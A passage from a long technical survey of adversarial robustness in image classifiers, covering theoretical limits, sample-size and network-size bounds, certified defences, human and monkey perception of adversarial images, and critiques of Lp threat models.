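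They then measured the smoothness of a generator trained on CIFAR-10. For a quarter of its images, any classifier can be fooled by a change no larger than a tenth of the image's L2 length. An image with every value at 0.5 has an L2 length of about 28, so a tenth of that is 2.8, several times the standard L2 radius. The result therefore doesn't limit robustness at that radius, or at 8/255 in L-infinity, since most changes of L2 length 2.8 exceed the L-infinity limit. For a quarter of the images, an adversarially trained network could be fooled by changes of 0.2% of the image's length, so the theorem left room for a fiftyfold improvement.

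### Measuring the limit on real photographs

The general bound depends on how slowly an error region can grow, and Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated this from CIFAR-10 images. They clustered the training images that had the closest neighbours, drew boxes around the clusters, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region, which kept errors away from the crowded parts of the data. One such region contained 5.94% of the test images, and 18.13% lay inside it or within 8/255 of it. A classifier that failed only in this region would have a robust accuracy of about 82%.

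For a fairer comparison with the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, they looked for a region about as large as that network's clean error of 12.7%. The region they found contained 14.22% of the images, and expanding it by the attack radius raised this to 29.21%, while the network failed on 52.96% under attack. On handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3, the expanded region contained 8.28% of the images and the network failed on 10.70%. Concentration of measure might therefore explain most of the remaining failures on digits, but not on CIFAR-10.

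The 82% figure was a cautious estimate, because another region might grow more slowly. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) searched among regions with a flat boundary and raised the estimate to over 93% at the same radius.

A flat boundary works well because photographs vary much more in some directions than in others. They probably vary a lot in average brightness. Suppose, for illustration, that average brightness has a standard deviation of 0.12 across pictures, and that a classifier mislabels only the brightest 5%. An attacker can raise the average brightness by at most 0.031, about a quarter of a standard deviation, so only about 8% of pictures are at risk. Points on a high-dimensional sphere don't vary this much in any direction, so every error region grows quickly.

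Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, also used the labels. If an attacker can turn an image of a cat and an image of a dog into the same picture, a classifier must get at least one of them wrong. Matching up as many such pairs as possible gives the lowest error that any classifier could have. Prescott and colleagues report that this bound is close to zero in L-infinity, and the distances that Yang and colleagues measured explain why. An attacker limited to 8/255 can make two images identical only if no colour value differs by more than 16 units, but the closest training images from different classes differ by 54 units in some value. The low bound is weaker evidence than it seems, because a much larger collection of photographs would contain closer pairs.

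*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) uses spheres again to show how data confined to small regions can escape the bound. In its 100-dimensional example, one class fills a small cap around a pole and the other covers the rest of the sphere. A move of 0.1 radians can carry any point of the small class into the large one. But few points of the large class can be moved into the small one until the perturbation approaches a quarter turn, because most of them lie near the equator. When both classes are confined to small regions, a classifier that cuts the sphere in half is quite robust. Photographs of cats and trucks presumably fill small regions too, although nobody has described those regions exactly.

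Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that the earlier estimates are too optimistic because they ignore labels. The best error region may lie far from any class boundary, among images that any sensible classifier gets right. A classifier that failed only there would be very robust, but no training method would produce it, because real classifiers make mistakes on ambiguous images.

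They measured ambiguity with CIFAR-10H, a set of labels that many people gave to each CIFAR-10 test image. A picture's label uncertainty is

$$1 - p_{\text{assigned}} + p_{\text{other}}$$

where p_assigned is the share of people who chose the official label and p_other is the share who chose the most popular alternative. It is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label and 2 if everyone agrees on a different one. The images that leading networks mislabel have much higher uncertainty than randomly chosen ones. When Zhang and Evans allowed only error regions with similar uncertainty, the estimated limit fell well below the earlier estimates. This suggests that ambiguous pictures account for more of the missing robustness than concentration does. The lower figure describes classifiers that make the kinds of mistakes current ones make, so better classifiers could exceed it.

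None of these measurements shows that a classifier near the limit can be trained. Mahloujifar and colleagues warn that finding one might be much harder than showing that its error region exists, or even infeasible. They also conclude that the impossibility theorems are no reason to give up. In July 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*, a text on the theory of deep learning, still treated the escape of real data from the sphere bound as an open question.

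### How many examples does robustness need?

A robust classifier may exist but take more training data to learn than an ordinary one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a problem where each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points in d dimensions. They set the noise level so that a single labelled example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. Learning one that resists L-infinity attacks of size ε takes a number of examples that grows roughly as ε²√d, whatever the training method.

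This happens, for instance, when each input has 3,072 values that average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise that has a standard deviation of 3.7. A simple classifier can use one training example as its weights, multiplying each value of a new input by the matching value of the training example and adding up the results. It gives the right class more than 99.9% of the time, but if an attacker can move each value by 0.5, its accuracy falls to about 2%. Using the average of ten examples as weights raises accuracy under the same attack to more than 99.9%.

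With one training example, the weights are mostly noise. The noise's effects largely cancel out on ordinary inputs but add up under attack, as in the linear account of adversarial examples. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise.

The size of the effect depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose values are all +1 or −1, with some flipped at random. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust, but rounding each value to the nearer of +1 and −1 before classification removes the attack completely. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, which helps explain why they are easier to defend than photographs.

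Results on CIFAR-10 largely match the theory. Adversarially trained networks do far better on attacked training images than on attacked test images, and extra images have produced some of the largest recorded gains. Carmon and colleagues proved that unlabelled examples can supply the missing information in the bell-shaped problem, then used unlabelled photographs to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

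The theorem is much less useful for predicting how many images CIFAR-10 needs, because photographs are much more complicated than two clouds of points. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the square root of that is 55, which might suggest that robust learning needs tens of times as many examples. The 2024 record network trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as CIFAR-10 provides, and still failed on a quarter of the test. The theorem also doesn't cover synthetic images, which are imperfect copies of the real distribution.

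### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

Training might also fail because finding a robust classifier takes too much computation, even with plenty of data. *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) constructs a problem of this kind with two classes. A training algorithm can quickly find a linear classifier that separates them, but small changes to the input make it misclassify. A robust classifier also exists, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify it, but the paper proves that no efficient algorithm of a certain broad type can find it.

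The proof covers statistical query algorithms, which learn only from approximate averages over the data. Gradient descent is close to this type because each update uses an average over a batch of images. Two classes can be almost identical in every such average and still differ in a hidden direction. An algorithm would then have to test an enormous number of directions to find the right one.

No test can yet show whether CIFAR-10 has this property. Researchers could fail to find a robust classifier because the search is hard or because they don't yet have the right method. Robust accuracy rose steadily between 2020 and 2024 with better images and larger networks. This is some evidence against such a barrier, since a steady rise would be unexpected if the useful patterns were hidden from gradient descent. But the evidence only covers the accuracy reached so far, and the last quarter of the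 test images could depend on patterns that are much harder to find.

### How large must a robust network be?

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a limit on the size of a network. Their measure of robustness is the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. A small constant means that the function is smooth and small attacks can't move it far. Suppose a network with p weights fits n training examples in d dimensions so closely that it also fits the random errors in their labels. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is then at least

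$$\sqrt{\frac{n\,d}{p}}$$

A network needs only about n weights to fit the labels, but about n × d weights to fit them smoothly.

The proof uses the same geometry as the theorem on spheres. In high dimensions a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so the probability that any particular smooth function matches the random errors in n labels shrinks exponentially with n × d. The number of different functions that a network with p weights can represent grows exponentially with p. Some smooth function will match the labels only if p is large enough to make up for the low probability, which requires about n × d weights.

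For CIFAR-10's training images, n × d is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. A WideResNet-34-10 has about 46 million weights, which is too few by this standard, and the formula gives a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.8. A WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million, which is more than enough. With the same training method (LAS-AT) and no extra images, the larger network scores only 1.35 points higher on RobustBench, a much smaller gain than would be expected if size were the main obstacle.

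The record network trained on 300 million synthetic images, so n × d is about 920 billion, roughly 2,500 times its number of weights. However, the law applies only to networks that fit the errors in their labels, and a network that sees most images once has little chance to memorise them. The law also assumes that the data concentrate much as points on a sphere do, and the measurements on CIFAR-10 suggest that photographs don't. If photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent directions, a much smaller network would be enough.

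### Certified defences

Defences with certified robustness have so far scored much lower than the leaders on RobustBench. If they scored close to the leaders, they would show that robust classifiers exist.

The most flexible method is randomised smoothing. It turns any classifier into a smoothed one, which answers with the class that the original chooses most often when random noise is added to the image. To certify an image, the computer makes many copies, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each, and counts the votes for each class. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the radius within which the smoothed answer can't change:

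$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here p_A is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the votes, and p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.58 in L2. The guarantee holds because a small shift of the image changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the votes stay the same. It holds only with high probability because the computer estimates the shares from a sample.

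The method works best when the original classifier handles noise well. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) combines it with adversarial training. The original classifier is trained on images altered to lower the probability of the right class, averaged over the noise, which makes the smoothed classifier harder to fool.

Smoothing does much worse in L-infinity. In a 32×32 colour picture, an L-infinity change of 8/255 can have an L2 length of up to 1.74, so the L2 certificate needs a radius that large. If the classifier gives all 100,000 noisy copies of a picture the same label, the largest radius one can certify with 99.9% confidence is about 3.8σ. Reaching 1.74 therefore takes a σ of at least 0.46, nearly half the range of a colour value, and noise that strong hides much of the picture. With a σ of 1, only about 96% of the copies need to get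 the same label, but the noise overwhelms the picture.

Other kinds of noise don't solve the problem. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that if a noise distribution certifies an L-infinity radius ε for every base classifier, the noise on nearly every colour value must have a standard deviation at least proportional to ε√d. Colour values only range from 0 to 1, but ε√d is 1.74 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and about 6 for ImageNet at 4/255 with 224×224-pixel images. The theorem limits what smoothing can prove, so a classifier could still be robust in L-infinity without smoothing being able to show it.

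Interval bound propagation does not use noise. It starts with the range each colour value can take under attack, then calculates the range of every unit, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the right class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no attack can succeed. The ranges quickly become too wide because the method ignores how units depend on one another. For example, if a unit lies between 0 and 1, subtracting it from itself gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0.

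Researchers therefore train networks to keep the ranges narrow, which lowers accuracy. Cullen and colleagues add that the time and memory needed grow with the size of the network and that exact methods restrict its design. Other methods limit the network's Lipschitz constant, and these can be ten times faster than smoothing but often certify smaller radii.

The certified model in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table is a five-layer network from 2020. It has 44.73% clean accuracy, 32.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 32.24% provable robust accuracy. The two robust accuracies differ by only 0.40 percentage points, so a loose proof doesn't explain the low provable accuracy. Training the network to be easy to certify also made it less accurate.

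Later methods have improved on it only a little. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) reported about 35% certified accuracy at 8/255, with about 53% clean accuracy. The 2024 record network has 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, more than twice that certified accuracy, but its robustness is not proven. Its true robust accuracy could in principle be lower, though years of attacks on similar networks make a large drop unlikely.

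Cullen and colleagues point out that a certificate shows only that a classifier's answer won't change for nearby inputs, not that the answer is correct. An attacked image can have a certificate for its wrong label, and a classifier that gives every image the same label would certify them all. Certified accuracy on a benchmark avoids this problem by counting only correct answers, but someone using the system on new images doesn't know the correct answers.

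### Which limits apply at 8/255?

The smoothing theorem is the only one of these results that clearly applies to CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and it limits a method of proving robustness. The concentration theorems describe spheres, noise and smooth generators. The record network's clean error is 6.32%, close to the 5.94% error region that Mahloujifar and colleagues found, so their estimate of 82% robust accuracy is a reasonable comparison. The record is eight points below that estimate and almost 20 points below the estimate of Prescott and colleagues. The latter estimate is above the ceiling of about 90% that the scaling formula predicts.

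Schmidt and colleagues' result also describes an artificial distribution, but its main prediction, that robust learning needs more data, holds on real images. It is the best theoretical explanation of why progress depended on extra images and slowed without them. The theorem on computation may or may not apply to photographs. When progress slowed in 2020, the largest networks were already larger than the law of robustness requires for CIFAR-10's own images.

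## Is human vision robust to the same perturbations?

No theorem rules out a classifier that resists changes of 8/255, and Raghunathan and colleagues, like many other researchers, take human vision as evidence that one must exist. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) argued that if the human brain resists a class of adversarial examples, this proves that a machine could too. If the same examples fool the brain, they wrote, researchers should perhaps worry less about making every classifier robust and design systems that stay secure even with a vulnerable classifier inside them. Before their paper, the evidence that human vision is robust was mostly that people looked at attacked pictures and saw nothing wrong.

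### Attacks made on ordinary networks

Elsayed and colleagues tested 38 people. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, and then a rapid series of high-contrast patterns cut short further processing. The participant pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The attack could change each colour value by up to 32/255, four times the CIFAR-10 radius, though on much larger pictures. The team built each attack on ten ImageNet networks at once, because an image that fools many networks is more likely to fool another one. They added a layer in front of each network to blur the picture away from its centre, much as the eye does.

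Any large change makes a picture harder to read, so a drop in accuracy alone would not show that people respond to the attack. As a control, the team turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size and texture but meant it no longer fit the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two networks outside the original ten on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the real attacks fooled those networks 57% to 89% of the time.

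People did worse with the real attacks too. In the cat and dog sessions, 22 of 35 participants were less accurate with them than with the flipped versions, and results were similar for spiders and snakes and for broccoli and cabbage. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with identical participant numbers, and probably the same data, in which the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the flipped control.

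In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat and dog for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". People picked the targeted class more often than chance in all three groups, so the attack had pushed them towards a particular answer as well as degrading the image.

With unlimited time, viewers generally still saw the original class. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit, participants made mistakes on 13.5% of attacked pictures and 8.9% of the controls. The researchers suspect that some of the effect comes from perturbations that cover up useful parts of the animal. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why time makes a difference. The brain has many feedback connections, which the attacked networks lack, and these may need time to correct a first impression. Alternatively, people with unlimited time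 may be just as vulnerable, but to attacks that can't be found using networks without feedback.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked whether people can guess how a machine will label an image. In eight experiments with five kinds of images, including television static, handwritten digits and natural photographs, people's guesses reliably agreed with the machine's labels. But a person can see that a patch of static shows no object and still guess which label a machine would give it, so these results are poor evidence that adversarial examples fool people.

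Dujmović and colleagues (2020) also dispute the agreement itself. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, they found that it was weak and varied greatly between people and between images. Much of the agreement that remained seemed to come from educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features, which worked because participants had only a few answers to choose from. In five further experiments that controlled for such factors, agreement fell to near chance.

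Veerabadran and colleagues avoided both problems by showing two altered versions of the same picture side by side, with no time limit. Both might show an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants chose the more cat-like picture in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Because only the question changed, a general preference for the sharper or cleaner picture could not produce the right pattern of answers. The perturbations ranged from 2/255 to 16/255. Three such experiments each had about 390 participants.

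At 2/255, people chose the version that the attack had targeted on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network that wasn't used to make the attack chose it on 85.3%. Averaged over all four radii, people were 5 to 7 points above chance, and the effect grew with the radius. The experiment was large enough to rule out luck even at 2/255, but a two-point effect is tiny, and it appears only when the original picture doesn't help with the answer. When participants had to name what a single picture showed, they made relatively few mistakes even at 16/255.

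Some networks produce more effective attacks on people than others. In a direct comparison at 16/255, participants judged on 60% to 63% of trials that the image made with a self-attention network (a relative of the vision transformer) was closer to the target class than the one made with a convolutional network. The perturbations from the self-attention network followed the edges of objects more closely. An attack made on the wrong network may therefore be a poor measure of how vulnerable people are.

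### Attacks made on robust networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this with adversarially trained networks. The images were 224 by 224 pixels, and perturbations could have an L2 norm of up to 30. Online participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine categories, such as dog, frog or insect.

Perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 hardly changed people's answers. With perturbations of the same length from a ResNet-50 trained to resist L2 attacks of length 3, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original picture. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people reported that category 60% of the time, where chance is about 11%. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target class, with a perturbation of the same length, had no effect. Viewing times between 100 and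 800 milliseconds made little difference, so short viewing time does not explain these results, though it may explain those of Elsayed and colleagues.

The gap in robustness between people and machines was smaller than any measured before. The team attacked one robust network and showed the resulting images to people and to a second network with the same design and training. It took perturbations about twice as large to make people err as often as the second network. With ordinary networks, the second network failed on tiny perturbations that did not fool people.

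However, an L2 change of 30, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of such a picture, would alter each by about 20/255, well above the usual limits for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Gaziv and colleagues call this a small budget because people withstand random changes of that size and because two natural photographs are usually much further apart. Their result shows that people are not stable in every direction within that distance, but it does not show how they would do at 8/255 in L-infinity.

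It also doesn't settle whether the attack fooled people or changed the picture itself, say from a dog into a frog. Elsayed and colleagues treated an unhurried viewer's answer as the truth, which is reasonable when that viewer still sees the original class. When even unhurried viewers see something else, their answers can't show whether they are mistaken. The researchers suggested that future work would need a better source of truth than people's labels.

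### Why nobody knows a person's worst case

PGD needs the network's weights, and nobody has the equivalent for a brain. In every experiment above, researchers optimised the images against networks and then checked whether they also worked on people. Such transferred attacks are weaker than direct ones. In Elsayed and colleagues' experiment, the attacked images reduced every network they were optimised against to 0% accuracy but failed on 11% to 43% of attempts against the two held-out networks. A person's accuracy on transferred images is therefore an upper bound on their robust accuracy, and possibly a loose one.

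Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, came closer to a direct attack. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing whose cells respond to objects such as faces. Their procedure ran over six days:

1. They showed the monkey photographs and altered versions of them for 100 milliseconds each, and counted the electrical spikes at each site.
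2. They trained a network to predict those counts.
3. They ran PGD on the network to find the change to a new photograph that should move each site's response the most.
4. The next day they showed the monkey the new images, and used the recordings to improve the network.

Their measure of sensitivity at an L2 radius ε is

$$\tilde{s}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} |r(x) - r(x+\delta)|\Big]$$

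Here r is the site's response, and σ is how much that response normally varies from one photograph to another. Dividing by σ makes brain cells and network units comparable.

The monkey's sites were about a tenth as sensitive as the units of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than the units of two adversarially trained networks. At a radius of 10, altered pictures from the class a site responded to least could produce 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for unaltered pictures from the class it responded to most. The altered pictures usually didn't look like the class the site responded to most.

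The true sensitivity of the sites must be at least as high as measured, because the attack used an imperfect model of them. The attack was still improving. At a radius of 1, a smaller change to the image than turning one pixel from black to white, the shift in response grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

However, each attack targeted a single site, and the monkey did not have to identify anything. The brain combines signals from many sites, and a perturbation fitted to one may have little effect on the others. The study is good evidence that small perturbations can change how brain cells respond, but weaker evidence about whether they would cause a whole animal to make mistakes.

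The table compares the four main experiments on one scale. For the two L2 studies, it gives the change per colour value if the attacker spreads the total change evenly.

| Experiment | Attack made on | Viewing time | Largest change per value | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Ten ordinary networks | 63–71 ms | 32/255 (40/255 when neither answer was right) | 4 to 9 points more mistakes than with flipped perturbations |
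| Veerabadran and colleagues, side-by-side tests | Ordinary networks | No limit | 16/255 | 52% chose the target at 2/255, against 50% by chance |
| Guo and colleagues | A model of the monkey's brain cells | 100 ms | About 7/255 | Cells slightly more sensitive than robust networks |
| Gaziv and colleagues | Robust networks | 200 ms | About 20/255 | About 90% of answers left the original class |

### The images that beat the best CIFAR-10 network

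Bartoldson and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 test itself, which none of the experiments above did, to find out why their scaling formula levelled off near 90%. Their network scored 73.71% against AutoAttack, failing on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. They asked three members of their research group and GPT-4, which worked from written instructions, to label the attacked and original versions of those images.

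The human raters worked at home or in the office over several days, with no time limit. They viewed the images on a web page, which showed the attacked version of each picture before the original. For each image, they chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. Every rater was less accurate on the attacked versions than on the originals, by at least 21% and by 25% on average.

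Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human accuracy on the whole test by assuming that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right. The average rater correctly labeled about 1,675 (64%) of the other 2,629, which brings the estimate to 90.46%.

They then sorted the 2,629 images into valid and invalid ones. An adversarial image is invalid if people no longer see it as its original class, even though the change is within the radius. A rater who can't tell what a picture shows will sometimes guess right, so an image counted as valid only if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

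Bartoldson and colleagues call 39% of the invalid images deceptive, meaning that most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. In one example, the label is "horse" but the attacked picture looks like a dog. The other invalid images are ambiguous. The researchers noticed that edges, textures and colours had changed in ways that mimicked parts of another animal, although the L-infinity constraint alone did not require this.

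Without the 727 invalid images the test has 9,273, and the network's score rises to

$$\frac{7371}{9273} = 79.49\%$$

The estimate for people rises to 96.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend scoring classifiers only on valid images and developing attacks that must keep the original class visible.

Invalid images could also harm training. In a preliminary check, the ten-step attack used in adversarial training made the same horse image look like something between a horse and a dog, but the network would still learn to label it a horse. If this happens often, adversarial training teaches some wrong labels, and filtering out such images might help. Bartoldson and colleagues haven't tested that.

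### How far to trust the 90% estimate

All three raters belonged to the research group. They knew from the web page that the pictures were perturbed and could see how well they were doing, which may have helped them. In a trial, GPT-4 gained about 5% when its instructions included a warning that some images might be under attack, but the final instructions omitted it. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that three raters is a small number and have put some of the images into a public quiz.

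Some of the original pictures were hard to read. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and the 2,629 are not a random sample, because the network failed on them. The reported fall in accuracy implies that the raters mislabelled roughly 11% to 15% of the unaltered versions. Those errors account for 3 to 4 of the 9.5 points that people lose in the estimate, which leaves only about 6 for the attack. Even 6 might be too high, because the raters saw an attacked version of each picture before the original, and the second look probably helped them.

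On the other hand, the average fall may understate the attack's effect on the raters. The network mislabels 632 of the test images without any attack, and AutoAttack normally leaves such images unchanged. If the raters saw these 632 images unaltered, the fall on the images that AutoAttack did change must be larger than the average.

The larger problem is that the attack targeted the network, not the raters. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that their figures show how often the right class is still visible, not how people would do under an attack aimed at them. GPT-4 correctly labelled 1,160 of the 2,629 images, so the method that gives people 90.46% would give it 85.31%, far above the record network. But the researchers warn that this doesn't make GPT-4 more robust than their network. An attack on GPT-4 itself would presumably lower its score a great deal. People's score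 might also fall under an attack on them, by an amount that nobody can measure.

The estimate also depends on which network the attack targets. Perturbations made on an ordinary network look like noise to people, and Gaziv and colleagues found that they barely change people's answers. If the 90% estimate had come from attacks on the undefended CIFAR-10 network at the same radius, people would probably have scored much closer to their accuracy on unaltered pictures. Attacking a network more robust than the current record holder might well produce more invalid images. So 90% is not a fixed property of the radius, and it could be close to the scaling formula's ceiling partly by coincidence.

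The revised score of 79.49% has a similar weakness. The raters looked for invalid images only among the network's failures, so removing them could only raise its score. A fair benchmark would need to exclude the same images for every classifier, which is difficult because the attack alters different images for different classifiers. The score is therefore more useful as evidence about this network than for ranking others.

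Even so, when unhurried people and a network agree on the same wrong animal, and the original picture clearly shows another, the most natural reading is that the attack changed what the picture shows. Fort's two lecture examples, in which an audience agreed with a classifier about attacked pictures, support this reading. Croce and colleagues meant the usual radii to keep the label correct, but at 8/255 the label becomes wrong for some CIFAR-10 images. The share is uncertain, but 7% of the test set is a reasonable first estimate for attacks on the best network.

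That leaves most of the gap unexplained. The 1,902 valid images make up 72% of the network's failures, and at least one rater classified each of them correctly, so they still contain enough information to identify the right class. But each rater saw only one altered version of a picture, while a classifier has to withstand every allowed change. The human results therefore show that the images themselves don't limit the score to 74%, but they don't prove that 90% is possible against a direct attack.

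### Would more human-like networks be more robust?

If people do resist these attacks better than machines, copying human vision might make models more robust. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, looked for signs of this in 118 existing ImageNet models using Brain-Score, a public collection of 106 tests. Some tests compare a model's internal signals with recordings from primate brains, some compare its mistakes with people's, and others measure performance on tasks such as recognising distorted pictures. The team then ran AutoAttack at L-infinity radii of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255, much smaller than the usual 4/255 for ImageNet, so that the scores would vary enough to tell the models apart.

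A model's average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the differences in robust accuracy between models. Similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% at the smallest radius and had no statistically significant link at the other two. Many of the individual behavioural tests correlated negatively with robustness at the larger radii, so models that behaved more like people on them tended to be easier to fool. The best predictors were tests of how a model handles texture and shape, but a comparison of existing models can't show whether changing how a network handles them would make it more robust.

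Hoak and colleagues had to drop seven models whose first layers imitate an early stage of the visual cortex, because AutoAttack could not run on them. An earlier paper had reported that this design improved robustness. Hoak and colleagues suspect that the attacks used in that paper relied on misleading gradients, as happened with many other defences.

Adversarial training might also make networks see more as people do. The results of Gaziv and colleagues suggest that it does, at least for small changes to photographs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested robust networks on images further from photographs. It used four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional and two transformers, and an image generator that made pictures on which two of them disagreed with high confidence. For example, one might classify a picture as a lion and the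 other as a race car. The study used 1,008 such pictures and 60 participants. Ten people judged each picture, choosing between the two classes with no time limit.

People mostly agreed with one another. The majority vote of nine participants predicted the tenth's answer 85% to 87% of the time. On pictures designed to make two classifiers disagree, each classifier matched people's answers only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. This was true even for pictures on which all ten people agreed.

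Part of that result follows from the design. With two possible answers and two classifiers that disagree, exactly one of them matches the participant each time, so the average over the four classifiers has to be 50%. One classifier could still have matched people far more often than the others, but none did. In a simulation where one classifier's probabilities also governed the simulated participants' choices, that classifier agreed with them 86% to 88% of the time.

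A test on 17 other robust classifiers avoids this problem, because none of them was used to make the pictures. These classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy didn't agree with participants more often than the others did. So gains on RobustBench probably don't bring a network's categories closer to human ones, at least within this group of leading models.

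The two sets of findings are compatible because adversarial training only controls a network's answers within a small distance of its training photographs, and the generated pictures lay farther away. The study therefore doesn't show that robust classifiers fail at the task they were trained for. Salvatore and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they measured how much of image space a network assigns to each class. They also examined CLIP, a model trained on far more varied images than those in CIFAR-10 to match pictures with captions from the web. The set of pictures that CLIP matched closely to a caption had over 135,000 dimensions, about as many as the class regions of an ordinary ImageNet network. A string of random letters gave a set about as large as a meaningful caption did, so varied training data alone does not seem to give a model human-like concepts.

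A possible remedy is to train classifiers to model what each class looks like, as well as how the classes differ. In an earlier study of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, such generative classifiers predicted people's judgements better than ordinary classifiers did. Nobody has yet run the same comparison on ImageNet, and better agreement with people would not guarantee a higher score under AutoAttack.

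## Was the Lp problem the right one to work on?

Some attacked CIFAR-10 images look to people like a different class, so researchers may have spent years on the wrong problem. Critics have argued this since at least 2018, mainly because an Lp limit describes neither what real attackers do nor which images people see as similar.

### Which attackers keep to small changes?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, compared the attacks that defence papers assume with attacks on real systems. They counted well over fifty recent papers in which the attacker receives a randomly drawn input and may change it only by a small amount, measured in an Lp norm. Many of these papers cited security as their motive, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable.

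Real attackers usually have more freedom than an Lp constraint allows. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can try to get past the software that recognises the broadcast by cropping the picture, since viewers will put up with that. A spammer composes an image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. Several defence papers cite the risk that someone could subtly alter a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. That person could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works reliably.

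Lp norms are also a poor measure of visual similarity. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel barely changes how it looks, but for most pictures the change is large in any Lp norm.

In the simplest attack in the paper, the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences raise the error rate on unaltered pictures, so they make this attack easier. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author who also helped write the 2014 paper on linearity, disagreed with his colleagues about how much this matters. He argued that, for security, it matters more whether errors are easy to find and repeat. The fast gradient sign method makes only one altered version of each picture, yet that version nearly always fools an undefended network. He suggested choosing a network by estimating how often attacks will occur. In his example, one robust network was worth using only if attackers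 supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs.

### When the picture changes and the answer does not

Adversarial training teaches a network to give one answer everywhere within the radius. If the radius also contains pictures of another class, the network learns to get them wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied these pictures, which they call invariance-based adversarial examples. If f(x) is the network's answer and O(x) the label people give, such a picture x* satisfies

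$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad O(x^*) \neq O(x), \qquad \|x^* - x\| \le \epsilon$$

In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but a network trained to be robust to changes of that size still classifies the image as a 3.

No radius avoids both kinds of error. The smallest change that alters a picture's class is usually smaller than some changes that don't, such as the one-pixel shift. A network trained with a radius below that smallest change can still fail on the larger harmless ones, and a larger radius makes it give the wrong answer when the class really changes. A better measure of distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as classification, because with such a measure, a classifier could copy the label of the nearest known picture.

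They tested the idea on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, a program looked for the closest training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within the limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Largest change per pixel (scale 0 to 1) | Program | By hand |
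|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

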